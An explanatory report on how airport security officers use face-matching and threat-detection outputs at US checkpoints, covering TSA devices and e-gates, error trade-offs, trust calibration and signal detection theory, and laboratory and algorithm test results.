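# How Officers Use AI Outputs in Identity Checks and Security Screening, and When Their Trust Is Well-Founded

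## How machine outputs reach the officer at a checkpoint

Security officers at airports and borders judge whether a traveller is the person named in the documents and whether the traveller or their luggage carries anything dangerous. For most of the history of air travel they did this by eye. Now face recognition algorithms compare travellers with photographs, and detection algorithms mark suspicious areas in images of bags and bodies. In most cases an officer sees the machine's output and then makes the final decision, so the output is a decision aid. Its usefulness depends on the machine's accuracy and on whether the officer follows the output when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong, usually within a few seconds. An officer's trust in the machine is well founded when it matches how often that kind of output is right in the conditions where the officer works.

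The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses machines of both kinds and screens passengers at more than 400 airports. It expected to screen more than 3 million people on each of two days in June 2026, according to ABC News' *New self-service TSA ID checks at some airports could help save time* (2026). At that volume, an error affecting one traveller in a thousand would affect about 3,000 people a day.

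### The identity check

Travellers meet the first machine at a podium in front of the X-ray lanes, where an officer checks travel documents. Wilson, in *Biometrics and Knowing Our Travelers*, a TSA slide presentation, divides the officer's job into six tasks. The first four are to establish whether the identity document is authentic, whether it belongs to the passenger, whether the passenger has a flight reservation, and what TSA's advance vetting concluded about the passenger. The last two are to direct the passenger to the right level of screening and to resolve by hand any non-match or other security problem. A device on the podium, the second-generation Credential Authentication Technology unit (CAT-2), provides results for the first four tasks, while the officer still does the last two.

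When a traveller puts a driving licence into the unit's reader, the CAT-2 compares it with a library of templates for genuine documents, which according to Wilson covers thousands of variations and versions. It also reads the traveller's details and looks them up in data from Secure Flight, the system TSA uses to check passengers against watch lists before they fly. The lookup shows whether the traveller has a flight from that airport that day, and whether they should get standard screening, enhanced screening, or the lighter screening of TSA PreCheck, a programme for people the agency has vetted in advance.

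A camera on the unit then photographs the traveller. The face algorithm converts this live photograph and the one on the licence into two sets of numbers, called templates, and uses them to compute a similarity score, which measures how alike the two faces are. The unit reports a match if the score reaches a preset threshold and a non-match if it doesn't. Comparing a live photograph with the photograph on one document is called one-to-one matching. The comparison runs on the unit itself, and the next passenger's scan overwrites both photographs.

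The CAT-2 has one screen for the passenger and another for the officer. The officer's screen shows the live photograph, the document photograph, the match result, the outcome of the booking check and the screening instruction. The officer can therefore repeat the comparison by eye and also look at the traveller in person. But the match result is on the same screen, so an officer who wants to form an independent opinion has to do so with the machine's answer already in view.

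Genuine travellers can fail to match because they have aged, grown a beard, lost weight or looked away from the camera, so a non-match may not mean that the traveller is an impostor (someone presenting another person's identity). The officer can retake the photograph, compare the face with the document unaided, ask for a second document or call a supervisor. A match leaves the officer with much less to do, since nothing on the screen prompts a second look and other travellers are waiting.

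TSA does not photograph travellers under 18 for face comparison, and adults may decline. *Facial Recognition Technology*, TSA's public account of the process, says the officer at the podium will check those who decline another way, without delaying them or costing them their place in line. For both groups, the officer does the face matching alone, as all document checkers did before the cameras were introduced.

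The number of travellers who opt out depends on how many know they can. The Algorithmic Justice League, a campaigning group that has urged TSA to halt the deployment, collected accounts from hundreds of travellers for a two-year study. It found that 99% had received no spoken notice that they could opt out and half did not report seeing a sign, according to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Dr Joy Buolamwini and AJL Release Report on TSA’s Facial Recognition Technology* (2025). People who send their experiences to a campaign are not a random sample of passengers, so the percentages may not hold for travellers in general. Still, they make it likely that many people pass the camera without considering an alternative, and that officers therefore get little practice at matching faces without the machine.

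### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

A face algorithm can go wrong in two ways. In a false match, the system reports that two different people are the same person. In a false non-match, it fails to match a person to their own photograph. Both depend on the threshold. If *s* is the similarity score and *t* the threshold, the two error rates are:

false match rate = probability that *s* ≥ *t*, given two different people

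false non-match rate = probability that *s* < *t*, given the same person

Raising *t* can only lower the false match rate or leave it where it is, and can only raise the false non-match rate or leave it where it is. An agency that wants to admit fewer impostors therefore has to turn away more genuine travellers, unless it gets a better algorithm or better photographs. Take some invented numbers. At one setting, a device accepts 1 impostor in 1,000 and rejects 1 genuine traveller in 100. At a stricter setting it accepts 1 impostor in 10,000 and rejects 2 genuine travellers in 100. In a lane that handles 1,500 genuine travellers a day, the stricter setting doubles the number of wrong rejections from 15 to 30, and an officer has to sort out every one of them. (Measured error rates for real algorithms are a separate matter, and vary a good deal with the quality of the photographs.)

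Bag and body scanners also use a threshold, but they score how closely a region of the image resembles a threat. A scanner makes an error when it fails to mark a real threat (a miss) or marks something harmless (a false alarm). A more sensitive setting produces fewer misses but more false alarms.

The terms "false positive" and "false negative" can mislead anyone who moves between face matching and bag screening, because a positive result is a reassuring match in the first and an alarm in the second. A false positive in face matching may let an impostor through, while in bag screening it delays an innocent traveller by a few minutes. The bag-screening error that endangers a flight is the false negative, when the machine misses a threat. An officer who reasons that the machine is "usually right" is treating errors with very different consequences and frequencies as if they were the same.

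### Matching without a document

TSA PreCheck Touchless ID lets passengers pass the podium without showing a document. PreCheck members can use it if they opt in through a participating airline and the government already has their photograph, typically from a passport. The camera at the checkpoint still takes a live photograph. According to Delta's description for its customers, the system then removes biographic information from the image, encrypts the image and sends it to a matching service at U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP). CBP's Traveler Verification Service turns the image into a template and, according to TSA, matches it against a gallery of templates made from photographs that passengers gave the government for a passport or visa.

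This is one-to-many matching. Unlike the one-to-one check at the podium, which tests whether the traveller is the person named on the licence, it starts with no claimed identity. The system tries to identify the traveller by searching the gallery for the face that scores highest and clears the threshold. A traveller who is in the gallery may be matched correctly, matched to someone else, or not matched at all. A traveller who isn't in the gallery should get no match, but may resemble someone in it closely enough to get one.

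The risk of falsely matching someone who is not in the gallery grows with the number of photographs in it. If the chance of a false match with any one photograph is *f*, and the comparisons are independent, then the chance of at least one false match in a gallery of *N* photographs is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, which is close to *N* × *f* while that product is small. If *f* is one in a million, the chance is about 1 in 200 with 5,000 people in the gallery and about 63% with a million. This is why the search covers only expected travellers, the people with bookings who have agreed to take part, rather than everyone who holds a US passport. Real comparisons are not fully independent, since relatives and people of similar age and origin resemble each other, so the formula gives only a rough idea of the risk.

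When the service finds a match, it sends a confirmation to a monitor. According to Wilson, the officer uses the monitor "to verify before directing the passenger to the appropriate screening lane". By this account the officer still decides, but in practice the officer may do less. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted one person as saying that travellers present only their face and "the officer just waves them right into the checkpoint".

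Because the passenger doesn't present a licence, the officer has less to check the machine's result against than in the ordinary CAT-2 process. But TSA still requires every passenger to have a physical ID on hand, and an officer who doubts a match can ask for it. If the service finds no match, the passenger goes through the standard check.

### Bags

After the podium, the traveller's cabin bags go through a scanner. Older machines X-ray the bag from one or a few angles and produce flat images coloured by type of material. Organic matter, which includes food and most explosives, appears orange, and dense metal appears blue. Computed tomography (CT) scanners X-ray the bag from all around and build a three-dimensional image. The officer can rotate this image on the screen and cut away layers, for instance to look behind a laptop.

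Detection software uses the same measurements to estimate properties such as the density of each object, then compares them with the ranges typical of explosives. If an object falls within one of these ranges, the software raises an alarm by placing a frame or a patch of colour over that part of the image. Some foods and toiletries are about as dense as some explosives, so a sensitive machine will mark many harmless items. Guns and knives must be recognised by shape, which officers have traditionally done by eye and newer software also attempts.

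The officer now has to decide whether the alarm is real, a step called alarm resolution. The officer first examines the marked object on the screen. If the officer can identify it as, say, a block of cheese, the bag may be cleared, depending on the procedure for that type of alarm. If not, a colleague opens the bag, looks for the object and may swab it for traces of explosives.

Besides resolving alarms, the officer has to look for things the machine may have missed. At a TSA checkpoint, the officer ordinarily looks at the image of every cabin bag, whether or not the software has marked it. Overreliance means following a wrong output when the officer could have known better. It can lead an officer to search a bag needlessly after a false alarm, or to look too briefly at an unmarked bag to find the knife inside. A hand search soon shows that an alarm was false, but if the software and the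 officer both miss a weapon, it leaves the checkpoint in its owner's bag and nobody tells the officer.

### The body scanner

While the bag is on the belt, the traveller stands in a scanner with raised arms. Millimetre waves, a kind of radio wave, pass through clothing and reflect off the skin and anything under the clothing. Software looks for places where the reflection differs from what a body alone would produce.

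Early versions of these scanners showed an officer in a separate room a detailed image of the traveller's body. After objections over privacy, TSA switched to software that analyses the scan and displays only a generic human outline, with a box over each area that needs checking. If the software finds nothing, the screen shows that the traveller is cleared. If it marks an area, an officer pats down that part of the body.

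The officer at the body scanner gets much less information than the one at the X-ray screen. The outline shows a location, such as the left ankle, but not the shape of the object, or whether the scanner detected an object or just a fold in the trousers. The officer cannot identify a false alarm from the screen and has to check by touch. The display gives the officer no reason to check an unmarked zone.

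### Decision aids and automated decisions

In each of these processes, the agency has to decide whether an officer judges the machine's output before the next step. If an officer does, the output is a decision aid, and if the output triggers the next step directly, the decision is automated. The same algorithm can be used either way, and one checkpoint process can include both. At many large US airports, for example, checked bags pass through scanners on a conveyor. A bag that sets off no alarm continues to the aircraft without anyone looking at its image, so the clearing is automated. When a bag does set off an alarm, an officer looks at its image, so the alarm is a decision aid.

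The body scanner comes close to this pattern, since in practice the traveller moves on when the screen is clear. TSA's wording leaves open whether the face check does too. TSA writes on the same page that the CAT-2 "assists" officers and that the agency uses face recognition to "automate" the manual check of identity documents.

TSA's new e-gates automate more of the identity check. The agency began trying them at Charlotte in the early summer of 2026 (Cudahy, 2026, *TSA trials new security 'e-gates' at major East Coast airport*). A PreCheck passenger there inserts an ID or passport into the machine and walks through when the barrier opens. The Newark version, which opened around the start of September, is for United Airlines passengers with Touchless ID, who need no document. They step into a booth, a camera photographs them, and the gates typically open within seconds (Cudahy, 2026, *TSA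 brings its new 'e-gates' to Newark*). Charlotte therefore appears to use one-to-one matching and Newark one-to-many.

Neither version requires the traveller to speak to an officer. TSA told ABC News that it moves officers from the ID stations to elsewhere in the checkpoint. Passengers and bags still go through ordinary screening, so officers still do all of that work. In the identity check, officers handle only travellers whom the gate does not admit or who prefer not to use it.

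The gain in speed is modest, about 3 seconds per passenger on TSA's figures, but the officer's position changes more. An officer at a podium could in principle catch a false match by comparing the two photographs. At an e-gate, a false match opens the gate, and no officer has a chance to notice unless someone is monitoring the photographs from elsewhere. False non-matches still reach an officer. Because impostors are rare, nearly all the people a gate turns away are probably genuine, and an officer who deals with them every day could easily start to treat every rejection as a technical fault.

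### How widely agencies use these systems

CAT-2 units are now standard equipment for document checks at US airports. TSA had deployed 2,095 of a planned 3,585 by February 2025 and had no first-generation units left in operation by then, according to the *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026) by GAO, Congress's audit office. Touchless ID has spread much faster. It began in 2021 with Delta in Atlanta and had reached 22 airports and five airlines by January 2026. The Points Guy, a travel news site, reported that it was at more than 60 airports by April, and Vidra, in *TSA Touchless ID Lands at 65 US Airports*, counted 65 in June.

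The e-gates remain a trial. In June, ABC News, citing TSA, listed Charlotte, Los Angeles and Washington's Reagan National as the airports involved. In September, Cudahy listed Charlotte, Reagan National and Newark. Three or four airports have therefore tried the gates, depending on whether Los Angeles is counted. Clear, a private company that sells faster passage through the identity check, has installed its own gates at dozens of airports.

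TSA had installed 1,011 of its newer checkpoint scanners for cabin bags by September 2025, roughly 45% of what it needs, according to GAO. Travellers may therefore still encounter older X-ray machines, and officers who change lanes or airports may have to work with different images and alarms. Body scanners that show a generic outline of a person have been standard at US airports for more than a decade.

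As of August 2025, TSA also has authority to let officers examine bag images from another lane or a remote location. Testers found this arrangement effective in operation but not cyber-resilient. It separates the officer who judges the image from the colleague who opens the bag. Unless the colleague reports what the search found, the officer at the screen loses the most direct way of learning how often the alarms are right. There is also little public data from working checkpoints on how often alarms are right, for either faces or bags.

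British airports, and many in the European Union, have passport gates that compare the traveller's face with the photograph on the passport's chip. In Britain, Border Force officers supervise a row of gates and deal with the people the gates reject. In October 2025 the EU began to phase in its Entry/Exit System, which records the faces and fingerprints of short-stay visitors from outside the Union so that border guards can check those visitors against the record on later trips. The legal duty to involve a person in the decision differs between jurisdictions.

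## Theory: when following the machine is the right choice

An officer should believe a machine's output when it is more likely to be right than the officer's own judgement. Even then, the officer may have good reason to check it if one kind of mistake is serious enough. Working out when these conditions hold requires some probability theory and a model of how people judge uncertain evidence. Much of the theory comes from research on cockpits, control rooms and factories, but it applies to checkpoints with little change.

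### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour. Trust makes it more likely, but it also depends on workload, lack of time and people's confidence in their own ability. An officer with forty people waiting may accept a match while doubting it. Another may believe a match and still ask for a second document because the procedure requires one. A supervisor who sees an officer accept every match therefore can't tell whether the officer trusts the machine or just wants to keep the queue moving.

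Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named three ways in which the use of automation goes wrong. Misuse is overreliance, in which people monitor the machine poorly or let its output bias their decisions. Disuse is neglect of a machine that could have helped, commonly because of false alarms. Designers often cause these by ignoring how rare the condition the machine is meant to detect is when they set the trade-off between false alarms and misses. Abuse is automating a job without due regard for the effects on the people who still work in it, who are left with whatever the machine doesn't do. An officer who deals only with travellers rejected by an e-gate has roughly this kind of role.

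Lee and See also use three terms to describe how well trust fits a machine's abilities. Calibration is the overall fit. People overtrust a machine if they expect more of it than it can do, and distrust it if they expect less. Resolution is how much trust changes when ability changes. An officer with poor resolution would trust a 99% accurate machine and a 90% accurate one almost equally, though the second makes ten times as many mistakes. Specificity is how closely trust follows a particular function or moment. An officer with specific trust might expect a machine to be good at reading licences, worse at comparing a face with a nine-year-old photograph, and worse still when low sun shines into the camera.

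People can base their trust in a machine on its past performance, on an understanding of how it works, or on knowledge of what its designers built it to do. Officers have little evidence of past performance because they hardly ever learn of a false match. They therefore depend on other people's tests to know how far to trust a match.

### Whether "trust" is the right word

Some philosophers object to calling any of this trust. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) distinguishes three accounts of trust. On the rational account, trusting someone means predicting that they will do what you need. The affective account adds that you count on their goodwill, and the normative account adds that you hold them to an obligation. A machine has no goodwill and cannot bear responsibility, so only the rational account fits it, and Ryan considers that mere reliance. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) illustrates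 the point by asking what it could mean to feel betrayed by a car. Ryan also worries that talk of trustworthy machines diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use them.

One reply, from Starke and colleagues (2021), is that people commonly speak of trusting bridges, cars and institutions. Hatherley (2025) answers in *Data over dialogue* that everyday usage doesn't show these things to be appropriate objects of trust. That seems right, but there is a better reason to keep the word "trust". An officer may expect the machine to be right and still override it, or doubt it and still follow it. Describing such cases requires separate words for the expectation and the behaviour, but Ryan uses "reliance" for both.

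*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also uses "trust" more broadly than these philosophers do, but concedes that the word may encourage people to think of machines as human. If trust is a prediction, it can be well or badly founded whether or not the machine has any goodwill. In *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (2025), experts on medical AI agreed that only "warranted" trust should be promoted, meaning trust that is justified, plausible and well grounded. Ryan's worry about responsibility still applies. An officer who trusts a match also depends on the people who chose the threshold, tested the algorithm and maintain the camera, and these people can answer for their mistakes, while the machine cannot.

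### Alarms and silence

It can make sense to trust a machine when it raises an alarm but not when it doesn't, or the reverse. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, calls acting on an alarm "compliance" and taking no precautions when there is no alarm "reliance", a narrower use of that word than the one above. The distinction is obvious for a bag scanner. In the face check, "no match" is the alarm, while "match" counts as no alarm, even though it appears on the screen, because it means the machine has found nothing wrong.

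The share of alarms that are real is the positive predictive value, and the share of silences with nothing to find is the negative predictive value. Let *p* be the base rate of impostors or threats, *H* the proportion of them that the machine flags, and *F* the proportion of harmless cases that it flags. Bayes' theorem then gives:

positive predictive value = *pH* / (*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

negative predictive value = (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*) / ((1 − *p*)(1 − *F*) + *p*(1 − *H*))

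The positive and negative predictive values both depend on *p*, so the same machine's alarms can be mostly right in one place and mostly wrong in another. In Meyer's analysis, how much people should follow an alarm depends only on the positive predictive value, and how much they should rely on the absence of an alarm depends only on the negative predictive value.

People only partly manage to judge a machine's alarms and all-clears separately. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) asked 60 students to look for the digit 3 in blurred grids of nine digits, a task meant to resemble baggage screening. Before each image, the machine showed a red cue if it had detected a 3 and a green cue if it had not. Students followed red cues about as readily when 75% of the green cues were right as when 95% were, as they should have. But when only 75% of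 the red cues were right, students did not rely on the green cues at all, although 90% of those were correct.

Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear misses more than false alarms, so that any fault in the machine makes them unwilling to relax. Half the grids contained the target, and the students learned after each one whether they had been right. Neither is true at a checkpoint, so officers may behave differently. If they react the same way, a scanner with many false alarms would have the benefit of making them look harder at the bags it doesn't mark.

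### Evidence and the criterion

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they give one answer. Suppose an officer compares a traveller's face with a photograph and forms an impression of how different they look, which we can represent as a number. The number tends to be higher for impostors, but it varies enough that some genuine travellers look less like their photographs than some impostors do. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* sets out the standard version of the theory, in which the numbers for each group follow a bell curve, and the two curves overlap and have the same width.

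Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. At 0 the officer is guessing, and at 5 is almost never wrong. The criterion is the point on the scale above which the officer answers "different people". It works like a machine's threshold, and moving it does not change d'.

Researchers calculate d' from two observed rates:

d' = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

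Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. An officer who stops 80% of impostors and 20% of genuine travellers has a d' of about 1.7. An officer who stops 50% of impostors and just under 5% of genuine travellers has the same d'. The two are equally good at telling faces apart, but the second needs more evidence before stopping anyone.

The best criterion depends on base rates and costs. In Landy's account, an ideal observer compares how likely the evidence would be in each case. Such an observer would answer "impostor" when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from an impostor as from a genuine traveller, where

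β = (genuine travellers ÷ impostors) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

If one traveller in 100,000 is an impostor and missing an impostor is only as bad as delaying a genuine traveller, β is about 100,000, and the officer should hardly ever stop anyone. If missing an impostor is 1,000 times as bad, β falls to 100. Landy says baggage screeners face the same conflict, because threats are so rare that a strict criterion makes sense, but missing a bomb is so harmful that a lenient one does too. He adds that people seem poorly equipped to find the best criterion when base rates are far from 50:50.

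### The best possible team

A machine with a similarity score and a threshold fits the same model, so one can calculate how well an officer and a machine could do together. If their errors are independent and each reports how strong its evidence is, the best strategy is to average the two reports and give each a weight in proportion to its sensitivity. The team's sensitivity is then

d'team = √(d'human² + d'machine²)

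If the officer scores 1.5 and the machine 2.5, the team scores about 2.9. If impostors and genuine travellers were equally common, the officer alone would be right about 77% of the time, the machine 89% and the team 93%. The team does better than its stronger member because independent errors partly cancel out.

Often the officer sees only a verdict, such as "match", and not the strength of the evidence, so some information is lost. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives an approximation based on work by Meyer and Kuchar. By this approximation, the best possible team has a d’ of about 2.7 instead of 2.9, assuming the designers have set the machine's threshold to suit the team.

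An officer gets the most from a bare verdict by shifting their criterion after seeing it, so that they need less evidence to stop the traveller after an alarm and more after a match. The size of the shift depends on the verdict's predictive value. If *q* is the probability that the traveller is an impostor given the verdict, and both kinds of error are equally bad, the ideal β is (1 − *q*)/*q*. When *q* is 0.07 after a match, the officer should override the match only if their own evidence favours an impostor by more than about 13 to 1. An officer with a higher d' reaches such odds more often, and so has reason to override more often.

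Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, tested how close people come to this ideal. In three experiments, 113 adults judged whether images of random dots, split 52 to 48 between blue and orange, were mostly blue or mostly orange. They knew that the machine advising them was right 93% of the time. They were right in about 84% of cases without it and about 90% with it, so they would have done better by following it every time. If they had combined its advice with their own judgment in the best possible way, they would have been right in about 96% of cases.

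The participants shifted their criterion in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. Their sensitivity was close to that of someone who follows the machine on a random 93% of trials and ignores it on the rest. In two of the experiments, the machine also gave a number for the strength of its evidence, which made no detectable difference. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, 2024) found similarly inefficient teamwork when people compared faces.

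### When the officer and the machine disagree

Take a machine that is right 99% of the time and an officer who is right 80% of the time, each equally accurate with impostors and genuine travellers. If their errors are independent, 1,000 checks will on average turn out like this:

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Officer right | 792 | 8 |
| Officer wrong | 198 | 2 |

The officer and the machine disagree 206 times, and the officer is right in 8 of those cases (about 4%). An officer who always follows the machine makes 10 mistakes, one who settles disagreements by tossing a coin makes 105, and one who always overrides the machine makes 200. Letting this officer override the machine reduces mistakes only if the officer rarely does so.

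The errors may not be independent. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier experiments in which people and face algorithms tended to go wrong on the same pairs of faces. Suppose the officer is right in only 5 of the machine's 10 errors, instead of 8, and is still right 80% of the time overall. The officer is then right in 5 of 200 disagreements, or 2.5%. But algorithms also make some errors that are obvious to people. Even if the officer spotted all ten of the machine's errors, the officer would be right in only 10 of 210 disagreements, or just under 5%, because the officer makes so many more mistakes than the machine.

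So the officer needs a way to tell which disagreements are the exceptions. Being unusually sure is one sign, but it helps only a little. Under the rule for shifting the criterion, this officer should override a verdict only when their own evidence favors the opposite answer by more than 99 to 1. Over 100,000 checks, an officer who followed the rule perfectly would correct about 30 of the machine's 1,000 errors and introduce about 18 new ones.

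Knowing the strength of the machine's evidence would help officers much more. Mueller and colleagues note that a verdict is more likely to be wrong when the similarity score is close to the threshold. If officers combined the strength of the machine's evidence with that of their own optimally, the 1,000 errors would fall to about 670. This is a theoretical case for showing officers the score, but the dot experiments give reason to doubt that people would use it well.

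An officer may also have information that the machine lacks. If the camera has photographed the person behind the traveller, the match result isn't evidence about the traveller, however accurate the algorithm is. If a traveller can't give the date of birth on their own licence, the officer has evidence that a face comparison can't provide. The 4% figure no longer applies in such cases, because the officer is relying on more than the two photographs the machine compared.

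The officer should consider how bad each kind of error is when deciding what to do, but not when judging how likely the traveller is to be an impostor. Suppose half of all travellers are impostors. When the machine reports a match and the officer sees two different people, the chance that the traveller is an impostor is about 4%. Asking for another document is still worthwhile if missing an impostor is more than about 25 times as bad as delaying a genuine traveller, and at an airport it may well be.

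### Ten impostors in a million travellers

Real impostors are far rarer than that. No agency can count the ones it fails to catch, but suppose there are ten among a million travellers, and that the machine has a false non-match rate of 0.5% and flags 99% of impostors. On average, it then wrongly flags about 5,000 genuine travellers and correctly flags 9.9 impostors. Only about 1 in 500 of its alerts is correct, even though the machine is right about 99.5% of travellers.

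The same machine gives these results at other base rates:

| Impostors per million | Alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Impostors the machine matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,001 | 1 in 5,050 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 5,010 | 1 in 506 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 5,099 | 1 in 52 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 5,985 | 1 in 6 | 10 |

An increase from 1 impostor to 100 adds only about 2% to the number of alerts. Officers could hardly notice this from their workload, even though it makes each alert about a hundred times more likely to be real.

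With ten impostors, officers have to sort about 10 real alerts from 5,000 false ones. If they wrongly clear 14% of the flagged impostors, which is better than people often do when matching unfamiliar faces, they let through about 1.4 impostors, compared with the 0.1 that the machine misses.

The checkpoint still needs its officers, because without them it would turn away 5,000 genuine travellers. But the machine may contribute less to security than its accuracy suggests. If officers also missed 14% of impostors when working without a machine, 1.4 of the ten would get through, about the same as with it. When officers look only at flagged travellers, the checkpoint stops someone only if the machine flags them and the officer then rejects them, so the machine can't make up for what officers miss. It does save officers from examining the other 995,000 people closely, but this catches more impostors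 only if they use the time to examine flagged travellers more carefully.

Such care is hard to sustain when almost all alerts are false. An officer who cleared every flagged traveller without looking would be right 99.8% of the time, so a long record of correct decisions is no evidence that the officer is checking. Mueller and colleagues note that people also miss a larger share of mismatched faces when mismatches are rare. In bag screening, Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, found that professional screeners followed alarms less often when a smaller share of them were real.

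For this reason, the best threshold for the machine may not be the best one for the team. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled a person and an alarm that watch partly correlated evidence. They found that the usual practice of tuning the alarm for its own performance does not give the best combined result, which also depends on the person's workload. Suppose a stricter threshold in the face check flags 99.9% of impostors but raises the false non-match rate to 2%, so officers face about 20,000 alerts instead of 5,010. If the extra work increases the share of flagged impostors that they wrongly clear from 14% to 16%, the total number who get through rises from about 1.5 to 1.6.

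"Match" and "no match" therefore deserve different degrees of trust. At the original threshold, about 995,000 travellers get a match, and on average about 1 in 10 million matches is an impostor. An officer who mistakes 20% of genuine pairs for different people would doubt about 199,000 of these matches. Even if the officer also correctly doubted 80% of impostors, only about 1 in 2.5 million doubts would be justified. A vague feeling that the faces differ is not enough reason to reject a match, though specific information such as a wrong date of birth can be.

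After a "no match" alert, the officer should expect the traveller to be genuine but still check properly, because the alert raises the chance of an impostor from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 500. If each check takes five minutes, travellers lose about 42 hours for every impostor flagged, and the agency has to decide whether catching one is worth that delay.

The figure for matches is the less reliable of the two because it assumes the machine flags 99% of the impostors who actually turn up. An impostor who can choose among stolen documents will pick one whose photo looks like them. If the machine flagged only half of these impostors, five of the ten would get a match, and officers would probably also find those faces the hardest to tell apart.

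## What tests of the machines alone show

The error rates in the examples above were invented, but real ones come from three kinds of test. In an algorithm test, the tester runs matching software on stored photographs and counts its mistakes. In a laboratory test of a whole device, volunteers walk up to the camera as travellers would. In an acceptance test, the supplier or the agency checks that a product meets the contract before it goes into service. The same product can have very different error rates in these tests, because each leaves out some of what goes wrong at a checkpoint.

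### Algorithms on stored photographs

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, runs the best-known algorithm tests. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on photographs the developers never see, including police mugshots, visa portraits and pictures taken at border crossings. For one-to-one matching, NIST finds the threshold at which each algorithm falsely matches a fixed share of pairs of different people. It then measures how many pairs of the same person score below that threshold, which are called false non-matches. Without the fixed rate, a developer could get very few false non-matches just by choosing a lenient threshold.

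NIST has tested more than 350 algorithms this way, according to *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, Biometric Update's account of the March 2026 results. With false matches held to one in a million, a new algorithm from Iris ID failed to match 1.08% of pairs of border photographs showing the same person, which ranked it 112th.

TSA's suppliers, IDEMIA and NEC, advertise their results in NIST's one-to-many tests. NEC (2026) announced in March that its algorithm had an error rate of 0.06%, or about 1 search in 1,700, when searching photographs of 12 million people. The algorithm ranked first in four of NIST's eight main categories. The reported result is incomplete because the announcement doesn't give the rate of false matches at the threshold used.

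In August, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it now led the visa and border search and all the mugshot searches, including the one with 12 million people. Its errors in the visa and border search had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. It published no error rates, and a 40% fall could be a drop from 1% to 0.6% or from 0.1% to 0.06%.

These searches are a poor guide to how well face matching works at a checkpoint podium. Finding one person among 12 million is much harder than comparing a traveller with the photo on one licence, or with the expected passengers in a Touchless ID gallery. But police usually take mugshots from the front, at close range and in decent light, so they are easier to match than many photos taken in a checkpoint queue.

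The algorithm at the checkpoint may also be older than the one in the ranking. *Face Recognition*, a NIST presentation (Grother, 2026), compares how four algorithms handled two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2024 algorithm from IDEMIA found a strong match, with a score that fewer than 1 in 2 million pairs of strangers would reach. A 2014 algorithm from NEC failed to match the photographs, because about 1 in 500 pairs of strangers would score as high. IDSL, the laboratory that staffs DHS's biometric test facility, therefore advises buyers to check that they are buying the version that was tested.

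Grother claims that a face search will succeed every time if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the person is in the database, the stored photograph is neither too old nor manipulated, and the new photograph falls within the "capture envelope". This is his term for the range of conditions in which face recognition works as expected. He limits the angle of the head to about 5 degrees up, down or to either side, and 8 degrees of tilt. He adds caveats for twins, covered faces, deliberate attacks and differences between groups.

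The agency cannot control many of these conditions. A traveller may have an old licence photograph and be looking down at a child when the camera takes the new one. Algorithm tests can include poor photographs, but they start with existing photographs, so they leave out cases where the camera fails to capture one.

### Whole devices with volunteers

The Science and Technology Directorate of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department, tests whole devices at its Maryland Test Facility. Sirotin (2022) reports that more than 200 commercial systems had been selected for testing there since 2018. The testers record how long each volunteer takes, whether the device gets a usable photograph, whether it matches that photograph correctly, and how satisfied the volunteers are. They also compare results between demographic groups.

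The facility's "rallies" pair cameras from some companies with algorithms from others. Defense Daily reported that in 2019 the testers combined 14 cameras and 15 algorithms and set a goal of correctly identifying 99% of volunteers. One tester estimated that an agency choosing a pair without further testing might have only about a 12% chance of success.

The 2022 rally tested four camera systems and ten algorithms on 575 volunteers from 54 countries. Volunteers passed through in groups of two or four, according to MeriTalk, so the cameras had to pick out several people at a time. Only 17 of the 40 camera-algorithm combinations reached the required identification rate, Defense Daily reported. Both rallies tested systems that photograph people automatically, which is harder than photographing one person standing at a podium. The rallies had different tasks and goals, so comparing their success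 rates doesn't show how much the technology improved.

The closest evidence on TSA's podium device comes from two tests, in 2020 and 2023. In 2020, the device made no comparison in 5.8% of cases, usually a sign that it lacked a usable photograph of the person or the document. Its false non-match rate was 3.8% and its false match rate was 0.17%. In 2023, it matched 99.4% of people, and 99.9% of those for whom it had captured both photographs.

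The 2023 figures imply that the device failed to capture both images for about 0.5% of people and failed to match about 0.1%. About five in six failures therefore happened before the algorithm had two faces to compare. A perfect algorithm would have raised the success rate only from 99.4% to 99.5%.

In a lane with 1,500 genuine travellers a day, officers would have to check about 140 people by hand at the failure rates from the 2020 test, and 9 at the rate from the 2023 test. Part of the improvement may come from differences in the volunteers, documents or lighting rather than the device.

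The 2020 false match rate is about 1 in 590, roughly 1,700 times the one in a million that NIST uses in its one-to-one ranking. The difference may reflect a more lenient threshold, which an agency can choose to avoid delaying genuine travellers, rather than a bad algorithm. However, NIST's false non-match figures apply only at NIST's threshold.

The 2023 success rates cover only genuine travellers. A broken device that reported a match for everyone would score 100% on that measure. An officer who hears that the machine is "99% accurate" might think it rejects 99% of impostors, which has to be tested separately.

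### When the camera is the weak point

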